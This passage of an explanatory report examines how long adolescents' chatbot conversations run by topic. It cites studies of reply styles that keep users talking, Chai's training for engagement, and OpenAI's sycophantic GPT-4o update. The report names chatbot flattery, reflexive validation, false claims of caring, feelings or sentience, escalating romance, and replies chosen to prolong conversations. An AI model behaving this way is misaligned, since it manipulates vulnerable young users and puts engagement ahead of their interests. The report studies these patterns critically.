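| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3.1% | 12.4% | 3.1 |
| Help with real-life social situations | 3.0% | 15.4% | 2.4 |
| Support for anger or frustration | 1.5% | 8.2% | 2.3 |

App-days with violence contained the most typed words on average, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and the two kinds of emotional support. The text of the article gives this order without the averages, but the company's State of the Youth report (Aura, 2025) gives a figure of more than 1,000 words a day for violent storylines in companion apps. That report used over 42,000 days of activity from more than 3,000 children, apparently much the same data as the keystroke study. A typical app-day in that study had six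 messages of about seven words each, or around 40 words in total.

The "violence" label isn't limited to threats. It covers any description of hitting, shooting or killing, including in a story, so a boy's pirate battles on a companion app would count in the top-ranked category. According to Aura, half of the violent exchanges also involve sexual role-play. The top three categories therefore probably all consist mainly of role-play.

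Self-esteem is not among the study's eleven themes, so there is no figure for it. A girl who wrote that she hated her face would probably be counted under support for sadness or anxiety. Talk about relationships is split across several themes. Hanna's account of what happened at lunch might count as talking to a friend, and if she asked what to say to the girl who had left her table, that might count as help with a social situation. Neither of those two themes is among those with the most words typed.

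Some of the role-play may also be personal. Maheux and colleagues were surprised to find so little support-seeking and suggest that young people may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. For example, a boy whose parents are divorcing could write a story about a runaway prince to cope, but his keystrokes would look the same as those of a boy who simply likes stories about princes.

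The product may matter as well as the topic. Children used companion apps such as PolyBuzz and CHAI mostly for role-play, but more than 250 of the 417 children who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness did so on ChatGPT. Children could be chatting longer on days when they role-play because stories are absorbing, or because the apps that specialise in role-play are good at keeping a story going. The ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

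### Only one side of the conversation

The keyboard recorded what the children wrote but not the chatbots' replies. The researchers therefore don't know whether a child or a chatbot introduced the violence, or whether particular replies came before the longest exchanges.

The number of words a child types is also an uneven measure of a conversation's length. A child writing a story with a chatbot has to type whole sentences, but a child doing homework can photograph a page of equations and type "solve these". In a conversation about a bad day, the chatbot may write long paragraphs while the child answers "yeah" and "idk" for an hour. Measured by the child's words, that conversation would be shorter than the story and hardly longer than the homework.

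The sample probably misses some of the most private use, because children could switch the keyboard off at any time and the researchers expect that they did so more often for explicit conversations. As in the team's other study, the children may also have had more supervision than most. Six of the nine authors worked for Aura.

### Long days collect more labels

An app-day was labelled with a theme if the theme appeared at least once, so longer days were more likely to be labelled. Suppose every message a child sends has the same 1 per cent chance of mentioning sadness. A day with six messages would then have a 6 per cent chance of getting the sadness label (1 − 0.99⁶), compared with 87 per cent for a day with 200 messages (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

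Suppose that sadness doesn't make anyone type more, and that half of all days have six messages and half have 200. The average day has 103 messages, but the average day with the sadness label has 188, because most days with that label are long ones. Sadness will therefore seem to make people type more.

This counting effect is much smaller for common themes. If each message had a 50 per cent chance of containing a theme, the theme would appear on nearly all the short days too, and its average would be 104. Tool use appears in 62 per cent of app-days and support for sadness or anxiety in 3 per cent, so the counting could explain part of the gap in words between them. But it doesn't explain why violence and sexual role-play lead. Each is five times as common as support for sadness or anxiety, so the counting alone should make their days look shorter, yet they are longer. Role-play's lead is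 therefore more believable than emotional support's lead over homework.

Mixed use adds to the doubt about emotional support, because children who sought support or friendship often used the same app as a tool on the same day, and every word they typed that day counts towards both themes. Hanna's plan for *Macbeth*, for example, would make her conversation about the quarrel look longer. When Aura (2026) announced the results, it described "conversations" with more words, although the study had counted words by day.

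OpenAI's researchers ran into a similar problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that scores a conversation by the probability that a random sample of its messages includes at least one that triggered a label, rather than by whether any message did. For a conversation of N messages, of which m triggered the label, and a sample of K, the score is 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 messages out of 200 mention sadness and the sample is six messages, the conversation scores 0.06 instead of 1. When the researchers applied the correction to data from a four-week trial, the overall pattern held but the heaviest users scored relatively lower. The same correction would be a good test of the keystroke ranking.

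A few extreme days also greatly raise the averages. The median app-day had 6 messages, but the mean was 44.5. For example, nine days of 6 messages and one of 391 would produce that mean. The longest app-day in the study had 2,865 messages. Because the ranking uses average words per app-day, a few very long days can move a theme up the list.

It also gives more weight to children who use the apps often. The median child had four app-days, while one had 364, which is possible in a nine-month study because a child who uses several apps in a day adds several app-days. Children who engaged in sexual role-play did so on nearly 12 app-days each on average, compared with about three for those who sought support for sadness or anxiety. The figures for role-play therefore come more from regular users, and those for emotional support more from children who tried it a few times.

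### 163 words or seven?

According to Aura's *Kids and AI* (September 2025), children write an average of 163 words per message to companion apps, compared with 12 in a typical text to a friend. Aura concluded that children have deeper conversations with AI than with their friends.

In the keystroke study, which used Aura's own keyboard, the median was 6.75 words per message and the mean was 8.74. The highest value was 124, which is below Aura's average for messages to chatbots. The study's median message to a chatbot was also shorter than Aura's typical text to a friend, although Aura had reported that chatbot messages were longer.

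Some difference is to be expected because Aura's figure covers only companion apps, while the keystroke study also includes ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, where many messages are quick questions. But companion apps are among the 88 in the keystroke study, and nothing in that study reached 163. The samples also differ. Aura combined an ongoing study of more than 300 children aged 8 to 17 with six months of data from more than 10,000 users of its app.

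How Aura counted a message may matter most, but neither *Kids and AI* nor the accompanying press release, Aura's *Kids Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Sex and Romance* (2025), explains it. If Aura counted several consecutive messages as one, the average would rise sharply, but it is only a guess that the company did this. The keystroke figure is the better one to use because it comes from a peer-reviewed article that reports the median, mean and range.

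Even if the figure of 163 words per message is correct, it does not show that the conversations were long. A child who sends two messages of that length and stops has typed 326 words, while one who sends 60 messages of seven words has typed 420 and probably spent much longer chatting.

### Turns by topic

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, though not for young users in particular. The study draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and gives the average number of turns for each topic:

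| Topic | Average turns |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 3.13 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 3.13 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 2.96 |
| Creative ideas | 2.91 |
| Personal writing or communication | 2.57 |
| Data analysis | 1.39 |
| Translation | 1.35 |
| Creating an image | 1.08 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 1.05 |

A turn here must mean a message and its reply, because a greeting and its answer would otherwise count as two turns. Conversations about relationships therefore averaged about three turns, or six messages. They were more than twice as long as translation requests and slightly shorter than tutoring conversations.

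This suggests that people talk longer when the first answer can't settle the matter. A translation is finished in one answer, but a quarrel with a friend or a proof in geometry needs explaining. Whether personal conversations are "longer" therefore depends on the comparison, and Hanna's homework could easily take more turns than her quarrel. However, the figures are averages for whoever used the service, and they could hide a few people with very long personal conversations.

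### A few heavy users

Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, self-doubt, pet names and requests for comfort. No person read the conversations. The researchers focused on users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT aloud. If someone ranked among the top 1,000 of these users by number of voice messages on any day, the researchers added them to a group of heavy users and kept them in it.

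About 6,000 of the heavy users spoke mostly English. For most signs, the majority of these users showed the sign in less than about 1 per cent of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. So even most heavy users seldom talk to ChatGPT emotionally.

The researchers then followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The records can't show whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in those users' lives caused the rise. The analysis also doesn't separate users by age, so it is unknown whether teenagers' emotional use is as concentrated.

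In one of its side results, from an earlier set of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. The researchers think that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If children do the same, the keystroke study will miss much of their most personal talk.

### Night after night

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether depressed people use ChatGPT differently. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, with a mean age of 36. The participants completed a questionnaire on depressive symptoms in the past two weeks, and 195 scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

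These 195 people did not use ChatGPT more often. Their median was 101 conversations, against 106 for the others. Nor did they, in the researchers' words, "simply have longer conversations". The differences were in what they talked about and when:

| Share of conversations | Fewer symptoms | More symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
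| Self-blame, worthlessness or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

The more depressed participants also came back to these subjects over time. Among people who had used ChatGPT in at least six different months, the more depressed ones had more months in which mental health took up over 5 per cent of their conversations.

Sehgal and colleagues' results don't rule out that personal conversations are longer than others. They compared people, not topics, and personal topics were a small part of what even the more depressed participants discussed. Mental health accounted for 5.7 per cent of conversations in the more depressed group and 3.1 per cent in the less depressed group. Even if those conversations were twice as long as the rest, the average conversation in the more depressed group would be only about 2.5 per cent longer, which would be easy to miss.

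Insomnia, worry or shift work could explain the late hours. The study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's symptoms better or worse. A language model assigned the topics, and the researchers describe its labels as exploratory. Teenagers have school in the morning and parents who may take their phones away, so the figures for night use may not apply to them.

The study shows that measuring length can miss an important pattern. Imagine two 17-year-olds who each send 300 messages in a month. Amir sends all of his in one evening, after his girlfriend leaves him, and then goes back to using the chatbot for physics. Leila sends ten every night because she can't settle without them. Amir's average session is 300 messages long and Leila's is ten, but Leila shows a sign of emotional dependence. Detecting it would require recording when she returns to the chatbot and asking her what happens when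 she can't.

Conversations can also be longer for mundane reasons. Users send more messages when a chatbot misunderstands a question than when it answers at once, so an irritating conversation can have as many turns as a slow but comforting one.

### The missing logs

No published study of young users' chat logs appears to compare session length by topic, let alone report it for conversations about self-esteem or relationships. The closest datasets are small. In one, from *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 11 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and four young adults aged 18 to 21 shared 344 conversations from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Snapchat's chatbot and other services. The conversations averaged 11.67 exchanges, each consisting of a message and a reply. The researchers collected them to test safety filters and reported one average for all topics. Participants chose which conversations to share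 and may well have withheld those most relevant here.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, written between December 2022 and January 2024. It focuses on studying, and its categories include seeking information and generating content but not personal talk. Companion apps may produce far longer sessions. Donated Character.AI logs average about 100 messages per session in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), but they mix emotional support with storytelling and romantic role-play.

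OpenAI has the records for a better study. One of its classifiers flags language about self-worth, but Phang and colleagues published how often the classifiers flagged conversations, not how long those conversations lasted. A useful study of young users would need complete sessions, including both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, with a topic assigned to each message instead of to a whole day. It would also need several sessions from each person, so that researchers could compare Hanna's talk about her friend with her own homework sessions and not with another child's pirate story.

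## What keeps a personal conversation going?

Personal conversations with a chatbot are short on average, but some last for hours. Researchers have proposed explanations involving both the user and the chatbot's replies, but few studies have tested them directly. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, forum posts and adults' chat logs, and it tends to explain why people start talking to a chatbot better than why they continue.

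An invented exchange of six turns shows where these explanations apply. Late on a Thursday night, Hanna asks ChatGPT how to text the friend who no longer sits with her at lunch. The chatbot drafts a two-line message, adds that this must hurt, and asks how long she has felt this way. Hanna has the help she wanted and could stop here, but the chatbot has asked her a question. She answers that it started in September, and that maybe her friend never liked her. The chatbot replies that anyone would be lucky to have a friend as caring as Hanna, and mentions that the same girl forgot her birthday, which Hanna told it last week. Hanna feels better and could put the phone down, but now she is also thinking about the birthday. She asks what happens if her friend doesn't answer the text. The chatbot says that it cares about her and is there all night, and offers to go through what the friend might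 say.

After six turns, Hanna still hasn't sent the text to her friend. The conversation might have ended if the last reply had said, for instance, that nobody can know how the friend will react until Hanna writes to her, and that it was late.

### Why the user writes back

Hanna's worry has no clear end because nothing the chatbot writes can settle whether her friend still likes her, whereas a homework problem is finished when the answer is right. This is an argument about worries in general, not a finding about chatbots. It also can't be the whole explanation, since conversations about relationships in the WildChat collection were slightly shorter on average than tutoring conversations.

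Some requests for emotional help have an end. For *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), the youth mental health organisation Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One young woman asked at about four in the morning how to manage stress, and the chatbot taught her a grounding exercise. A teenage boy wanted to calm down before a tense football match and said that the suggested steps helped. Both asked for something to do. Hanna also started with a practical request, for a text message, but in her last question she asks for certainty, which the chatbot can't give her.

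Disclosure may also encourage more disclosure. When someone admits something painful and gets a kind response, the next admission is easier. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a chatbot's emotional disclosures led users to disclose more deeply, and in which disclosure on both sides increased trust. But deeper disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a longer conversation, since a pupil can disclose more in one sentence about a parent's drinking than in an hour about who sat where at lunch.

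The researchers' own material consists of 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. A language model classified the writers as probably aged 13 to 17 based on the text. In a check on 1,000 posts, it missed about a quarter of those by teenagers, and nobody verified the writers' real ages. The researchers also searched for words related to attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts show what some teenagers go through but not how many do. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers. One user said they could tell the chatbot things because no real person was there to judge them.

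Reassurance may wear off. In theory, a comforting reply relieves the worry for a while but leaves its cause in place, so the user asks again. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can encourage this when instant affirmation is easier than tolerating disagreement or asking a person for help. That is their interpretation of the posts, which contain no measure of how long the comfort lasted. If the theory is right, users should also return more often, and this may be clearer than any effect on session length, because a user might feel reassured after ten minutes and come back a few hours later.

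A human listener usually ends a conversation eventually because she gets tired, has homework or falls asleep, but a chatbot never does. One young woman told Hopelab that she now goes to ChatGPT before people because she doesn't want to wait two or three days for a call or a text. Another interviewee had got so used to instant replies that they became "really irritated" when friends were slow to answer, and did not think this had been good for them.

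Some young people also confide in chatbots to avoid burdening their friends. "You don't want to trauma dump all over your friends, obviously," a young woman said in the same interviews. Another young adult used to confide in a friend about a partner. After the friend went through a break-up and couldn't bear to hear about conflicts, the young adult talked to a chatbot instead, out of consideration for the friend. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports similar views from seven undergraduates aged 21 and 22, one of whom said that with AI there was no worry about saying the wrong thing or hurting its feelings. Their accounts illustrate the motive, but seven students are too few to show how common it is.

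Young people also confided in chatbots because they feared being judged. A teenage girl told Hopelab that she asked a chatbot about her body because she felt no judgement there, and young adults said they trusted it not to use their secrets against them. One believed that deleting a ChatGPT log was enough to keep it private, which is risky to assume because the company may keep a copy on its servers.

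All these reasons explain why someone might choose a chatbot over a person, not why one conversation lasted two hours and another five minutes. They affect length only indirectly, by removing things that would otherwise cut a conversation short, such as embarrassment or a tired friend. Hopelab does not report how many of the 30 interviewees mentioned each reason, and some firmly opposed using AI for emotional support at all.

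### Why adolescence may strengthen the pull

The argument that adolescents are more susceptible comes from developmental psychology. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) combines research on 13- to 18-year-olds with expert consultations. Adolescents are especially sensitive to social feedback, so losing a place at the lunch table may hurt Hanna more than a similar snub would hurt her mother. They are also turning from their parents towards their peers. Hanna would normally take a problem like this to her best friend, but the problem is with that friend, and the chatbot can talk much as a friend would. Finally, the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature before those that support self-control and planning. Hanna could explain at noon why she should sleep before a school day, but she may find that harder to act on at midnight, when she is upset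 and has a kind reply on the screen.

Namvarpour and colleagues also cite teenagers' wish for independence as a reason these conversations continue. A teenager may still need guidance but not want to ask a parent for it, and a chatbot gives advice without anyone's permission or an appointment.

This explanation of chatbot use is still a theory. Research on adolescents in general supports its individual steps, but does not show that a 15-year-old finds it harder than a 35-year-old to end a conversation with ChatGPT. The same sensitivity to feedback may also help adolescents. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that they can benefit more than most from support with a clear purpose, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation. In Hanna's case, that would mean practising what to say to her friend and then saying it.

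The same synthesis explains why an easy conversation may not be the most useful one. Adolescents learn partly by adjusting their behavior after a joke falls flat or a friend objects. A chatbot that is always patient and mostly agrees gives them fewer reasons to adjust.

### What the replies contribute

According to Namvarpour and colleagues, a companion chatbot feels like a partner because it answers what the user has just said, has a history with them, and seems to be someone. They call this impression perceived reciprocity and offer it as a way to study these relationships, not as a proven cause of dependence. Several chatbot behaviors could create this impression, but the evidence that they prolong conversations is stronger for some than for others.

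**Emotional mirroring** means answering a feeling with a similar feeling. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied over 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots, posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions, and the researchers compared each user's message with the reply. Joy carried over most. When a user's message scored 0.3 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.1 higher on average. Sadness carried over half as strongly, and anger a third as strongly. The chatbots therefore only partly followed the user's mood, and overall their messages were more joyful and less angry than the users'.

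Some of this match may come from the topic, since a reply to someone whose dog has died will contain sad words whether or not the writer is mirroring them. The screenshots averaged only five or six turns, so they can't show whether mirroring makes a conversation longer. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post sensational snippets. Chatbots have also changed a good deal since 2023.

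**Validation**, or telling users they are right to feel as they do, can give them a reason to keep returning. A teenage girl told Hopelab that a chatbot "agrees with whatever you want to hear". Once you have something like that, she asked, "why would you go talk to somebody who might disagree with you?" Others find the agreement annoying. Caroline Figueroa, a research fellow, reports on interviews with 48 people aged 14 to 22, many of whom wanted chatbots to challenge them more and give shorter answers. One said that when they mentioned very minor conflicts, the chatbot "would jump straight to, like, he's mistreating you".

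That last example suggests how validation could lengthen a conversation, since mistreatment takes longer to discuss than a forgotten birthday. Validation might also prolong the quarrel. Hopelab summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), in which people who took personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to accept responsibility and apologise. If Hanna owes her friend an apology and doesn't make it, she'll have more to talk about next week. But validation can end a conversation just as easily, since a girl worried that she did something awful may go to sleep once she hears that she didn't.

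**Follow-up questions** are the most obvious way to get another message, because ignoring one feels a little like walking away while someone is talking. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier studies that treat questions in return as a form of reciprocity and link reciprocity to satisfaction and continued use. Continued use could mean many short visits, though, rather than long conversations. Questions are also part of giving good advice, especially when the chatbot has heard only one side. Asking Hanna what she wanted her friend to know would have improved the text message. Instead, the chatbot asked how long she had felt this way, which opened a new subject.

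**Memory** of personal details can make a chatbot feel more familiar and encourage disclosure, while inaccurate or tactless recall damages trust, according to studies reviewed by Namvarpour and colleagues. Memory could either shorten or lengthen a conversation. A chatbot that remembers the background needs fewer messages to reach the point, but it can also bring up remembered details, such as a birthday. Forgetting also leads to more messages. Some users in the Reddit posts kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and others copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same companion.

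**Claims of feeling** include "I care about you" and, on some companion apps, signs of hurt. One Reddit user said that when they told a character they would be away for a while, it seemed upset and didn't want them to go. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. These accounts seem at odds with the idea that chatbots are attractive because a chatbot can't be burdened. A character that acts hurt brings back the obligation the user was glad to escape, which may keep them in the conversation.

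Seeing a chatbot as human-like is associated with dependence, at least among adults. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adult users in China recruited through online communities for AI companions, and 283 of them were aged 18 to 25. The questionnaire measured how human the chatbot seemed, how far talking to it satisfied needs such as connection, and problematic emotional dependence. Among people whose needs it satisfied equally, those who scored one standard deviation higher on seeing it as human scored 0.385 standard deviations higher on dependence.

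Part of that link may arise because both questionnaires cover the chatbot's apparent understanding. Liu and colleagues also questioned everyone only once, so they can't rule out that people who already depend on a chatbot come to see it as more human.

### Romantic messages and long conversations

The most direct evidence on conversation length comes from an extreme group. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Together they contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of these conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067.

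A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The researchers then ran a separate regression for each feature, a calculation that estimates how one quantity varies with others:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × position + error

The label is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Position is the fraction of the conversation that has already passed. Because the equation uses logarithms, e raised to the power β₁ is the number of messages remaining after a message with the feature, divided by the number remaining after one without it at the same position. If β₁ were 0.7, for example, this ratio would be about 2. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Conversations also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to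 be conscious or to have feelings.

Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages occur in much longer conversations, but this does not show that romance prolongs them. Their equation accounts for each message's relative position in its conversation, so the ratio of remaining messages is also the ratio of total lengths. For example, 20 messages remain halfway through a 40-message conversation, and 40 remain halfway through an 80-message one. Romantic messages would also occur in longer conversations if users and chatbots only became romantic after talking for hours.

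A better test of timing would take only conversations that had reached a certain length, for example fifty messages. Researchers could then compare how many more messages followed in those that had turned romantic by that point and those that had not. Even this would not prove that romance prolongs conversations, because users who want romance may be keener to stay.

Differences between people could also produce the ratio. One participant's conversations had a median of 196 messages and another's had a median of 6. If the first often talked about love and the second about physics, romantic messages would be associated with long conversations even if romance had never lengthened anyone's conversation. The equation doesn't account for who the user was, although one user supplied 31 per cent of all the messages. The researchers allowed for the grouping of messages by participant when they calculated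 the margins of error, but this doesn't change the ratio.

In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. This resembles the loop in which one party's self-disclosure prompts the other's. However, some of these users were role-playing love stories, so a chatbot that answered in character was doing what they had asked.

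For the average participant, 65 per cent of the chatbot's messages contained affirmation or encouragement. Because praise was so common, it is harder to connect with why some conversations lasted longer than others, though it may help explain why these people talked to chatbots so much.

The few participants who gave their age were all 30 or older. One man of at least 50 had a conversation of 1,542 messages, so very long conversations aren't limited to adolescents. The ratio shouldn't be applied to teenagers, or to adults whose chatbot use hasn't harmed them. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for studies that can test causation.

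### A warm chatbot and a plain one

For an experiment in *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parents online, each with one child aged 11 to 15, and showed parent and child the same two written conversations in random order. In both, a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and eventually decides to say something the next day.

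The relational chatbot talks like a friend. It says that it cares, that it is "always here to listen" and that it is proud of the pupil. The transparent chatbot says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talks about what many students go through instead of claiming feelings of its own. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

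Among 253 adolescents, 67 per cent preferred the relational chatbot, 14 per cent preferred the transparent one and 19 per cent found them equally good. Another 31 didn't want to chat with either or weren't sure, and including them lowers the relational chatbot's share to about 60 per cent. Parents were more cautious, but of those who gave one of the same three answers, 53 per cent preferred the relational chatbot and 29 per cent the transparent one.

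The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Adolescents may well have found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, since the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky because the gap in helpfulness (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which the researchers treat as real.

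Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10). They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably weaker than those of adolescents who preferred the transparent one. Parents' ratings of depressive symptoms did not differ.

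These results fit the idea that young people with less support find a friendly chatbot more appealing. The children who chose it were not necessarily in trouble, since their average anxiety was close to the norm for their age. The contrast is sharp partly because the transparent group, which was small at about 35 adolescents, was unusually calm. Age made little difference between 11 and 15, although the younger ones trusted the relational chatbot slightly more. Boys rated it higher than girls did on every measure.

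It is unclear which part of the relational style appealed to them. The relational chatbot used the first person, said it was proud of the pupil, promised support and asked a follow-up question ("Want to talk about it?"). The transparent chatbot did none of these things, though it called the pupil's decision thoughtful. It also sounded stiff, with lines such as "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork." The choices did not include a warm chatbot that admitted to having no feelings.

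More importantly, the experiment could not measure how long adolescents would keep talking, because they read the conversations rather than taking part in them. The transparent conversation was one exchange longer because it was written that way. The experiment shows which chatbot adolescents say they would rather talk to, but a preference formed in a 15-minute survey may not last through a month of conversations.

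It is also hard to reconcile with what other young people say they want. Many of Figueroa's interviewees asked for shorter and less agreeable replies, though one teenage girl wanted the chatbot to sound more like a friend texting. In the experiment, most of the younger adolescents who were shown two finished conversations picked the chatbot that flattered the pupil and promised to be there at any time, so a company that chose its chatbot's style by such a vote would pick that one too.

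## Do companies build chatbots to hold young users' attention?

At least one company has trained a chatbot to make conversations longer. Despite doubts from some of its own testers, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that people came back to more often. The evidence doesn't show that either company was targeting young users in particular, and most of it concerns adults or people whose ages weren't published.

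The accusation that chatbots are built to hold attention can mean several things. A company may train its model directly for longer conversations, the clearest form of engagement optimisation. It may train the model on users' approval and get longer conversations as a side effect. Or it may add features and charge for them in ways that make return visits profitable. A long conversation doesn't prove any of these, since Hanna's worry about her friend is hard to settle and could take a long time to discuss with any chatbot.

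### Training for longer conversations

The best-documented case of training chatbots directly to hold users' attention is Chai, a companion app with characters written as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how they used the app's records to learn which replies people tend to answer.

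The researchers took replies that the chatbot had sent and labelled each one by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote back and as a failure if the conversation ended there. They used these labels to train a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a user was to answer a given reply. Then, whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers checked the result with an A/B test, in which they randomly assigned users to get either the selected replies or ordinary ones and compared what the two groups did.

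Suppose Hanna shows the chatbot her text message and asks whether to send it. The replies and percentages here are invented.

| Possible reply | Chance that Hanna writes back |
|---|---|
| "It's a kind message. Send it, then get some sleep." | 30% |
| "You could also talk to her at school tomorrow." | 55% |
| "That sounds painful. How was she with you today?" | 70% |
| "Before you send it, one thing about her worries me." | 85% |

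The reply at the top of the table gives the best advice, but the app sends the one at the bottom because the top one leaves Hanna with nothing to ask. The app picks whichever reply is most likely to get an answer. That reply can also be useful, but the scoring doesn't measure whether Hanna ever sends the text.

Small differences in these chances add up over a conversation. If the app chose among the four replies at random, Hanna would write back 60 per cent of the time. If every reply has the same chance p of getting an answer, the user sends p/(1 − p) further messages on average, or 1.5 messages when p = 0.6 and 5.7 when p = 0.85.

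Chai's actual gains were smaller, probably because four replies from one model to the same message seldom differ that much. Selection trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51 per cent longer, measured in user messages per session. The researchers excluded conversations of more than 100 messages because a few enormous ones would have made the average unstable, so the experiment does not show whether selection also lengthens extreme conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1 per cent had more than 5,000.

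In the most useful result, conversation length and return visits did not rise and fall together. For thirty days, the researchers compared reward models, including one that predicted whether the user would write back and another that predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of requesting a new one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
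|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All the changes are relative to a chatbot without a reward model. If 100 of every 1,000 new users of that chatbot would still be active on day 30, a gain of 30.3 per cent would raise the number to about 130. The day-30 figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so their order is fairly secure but the exact gaps are not. Choosing replies that people accepted barely lengthened conversations, yet it brought more people back than choosing replies that people answered. A company that wants users to return the following month therefore has little reason to make each session as long as possible.

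Irvine and colleagues describe what one company, Chai, did in 2022 and 2023 with a chatbot far weaker than today's. They also planned to retrain the chatbot itself on the newest conversations, but they don't report whether Chai did so. The paper is rough, and some numbers are still blank. Its abstract gives gains in conversation length of up to 70 per cent, but the largest gain in the tables and text is 54 per cent. The paper doesn't include users' ages.

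### Training on approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a user's thumbs-up on a reply can affect a chatbot's training. In one stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the company decides how much each one counts.

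Those weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. For example, an honest reply to Hanna might score 0.8 on everything except user ratings and 0.4 on ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

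OpenAI believes that something similar happened in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback to an earlier version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces part of the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

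Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

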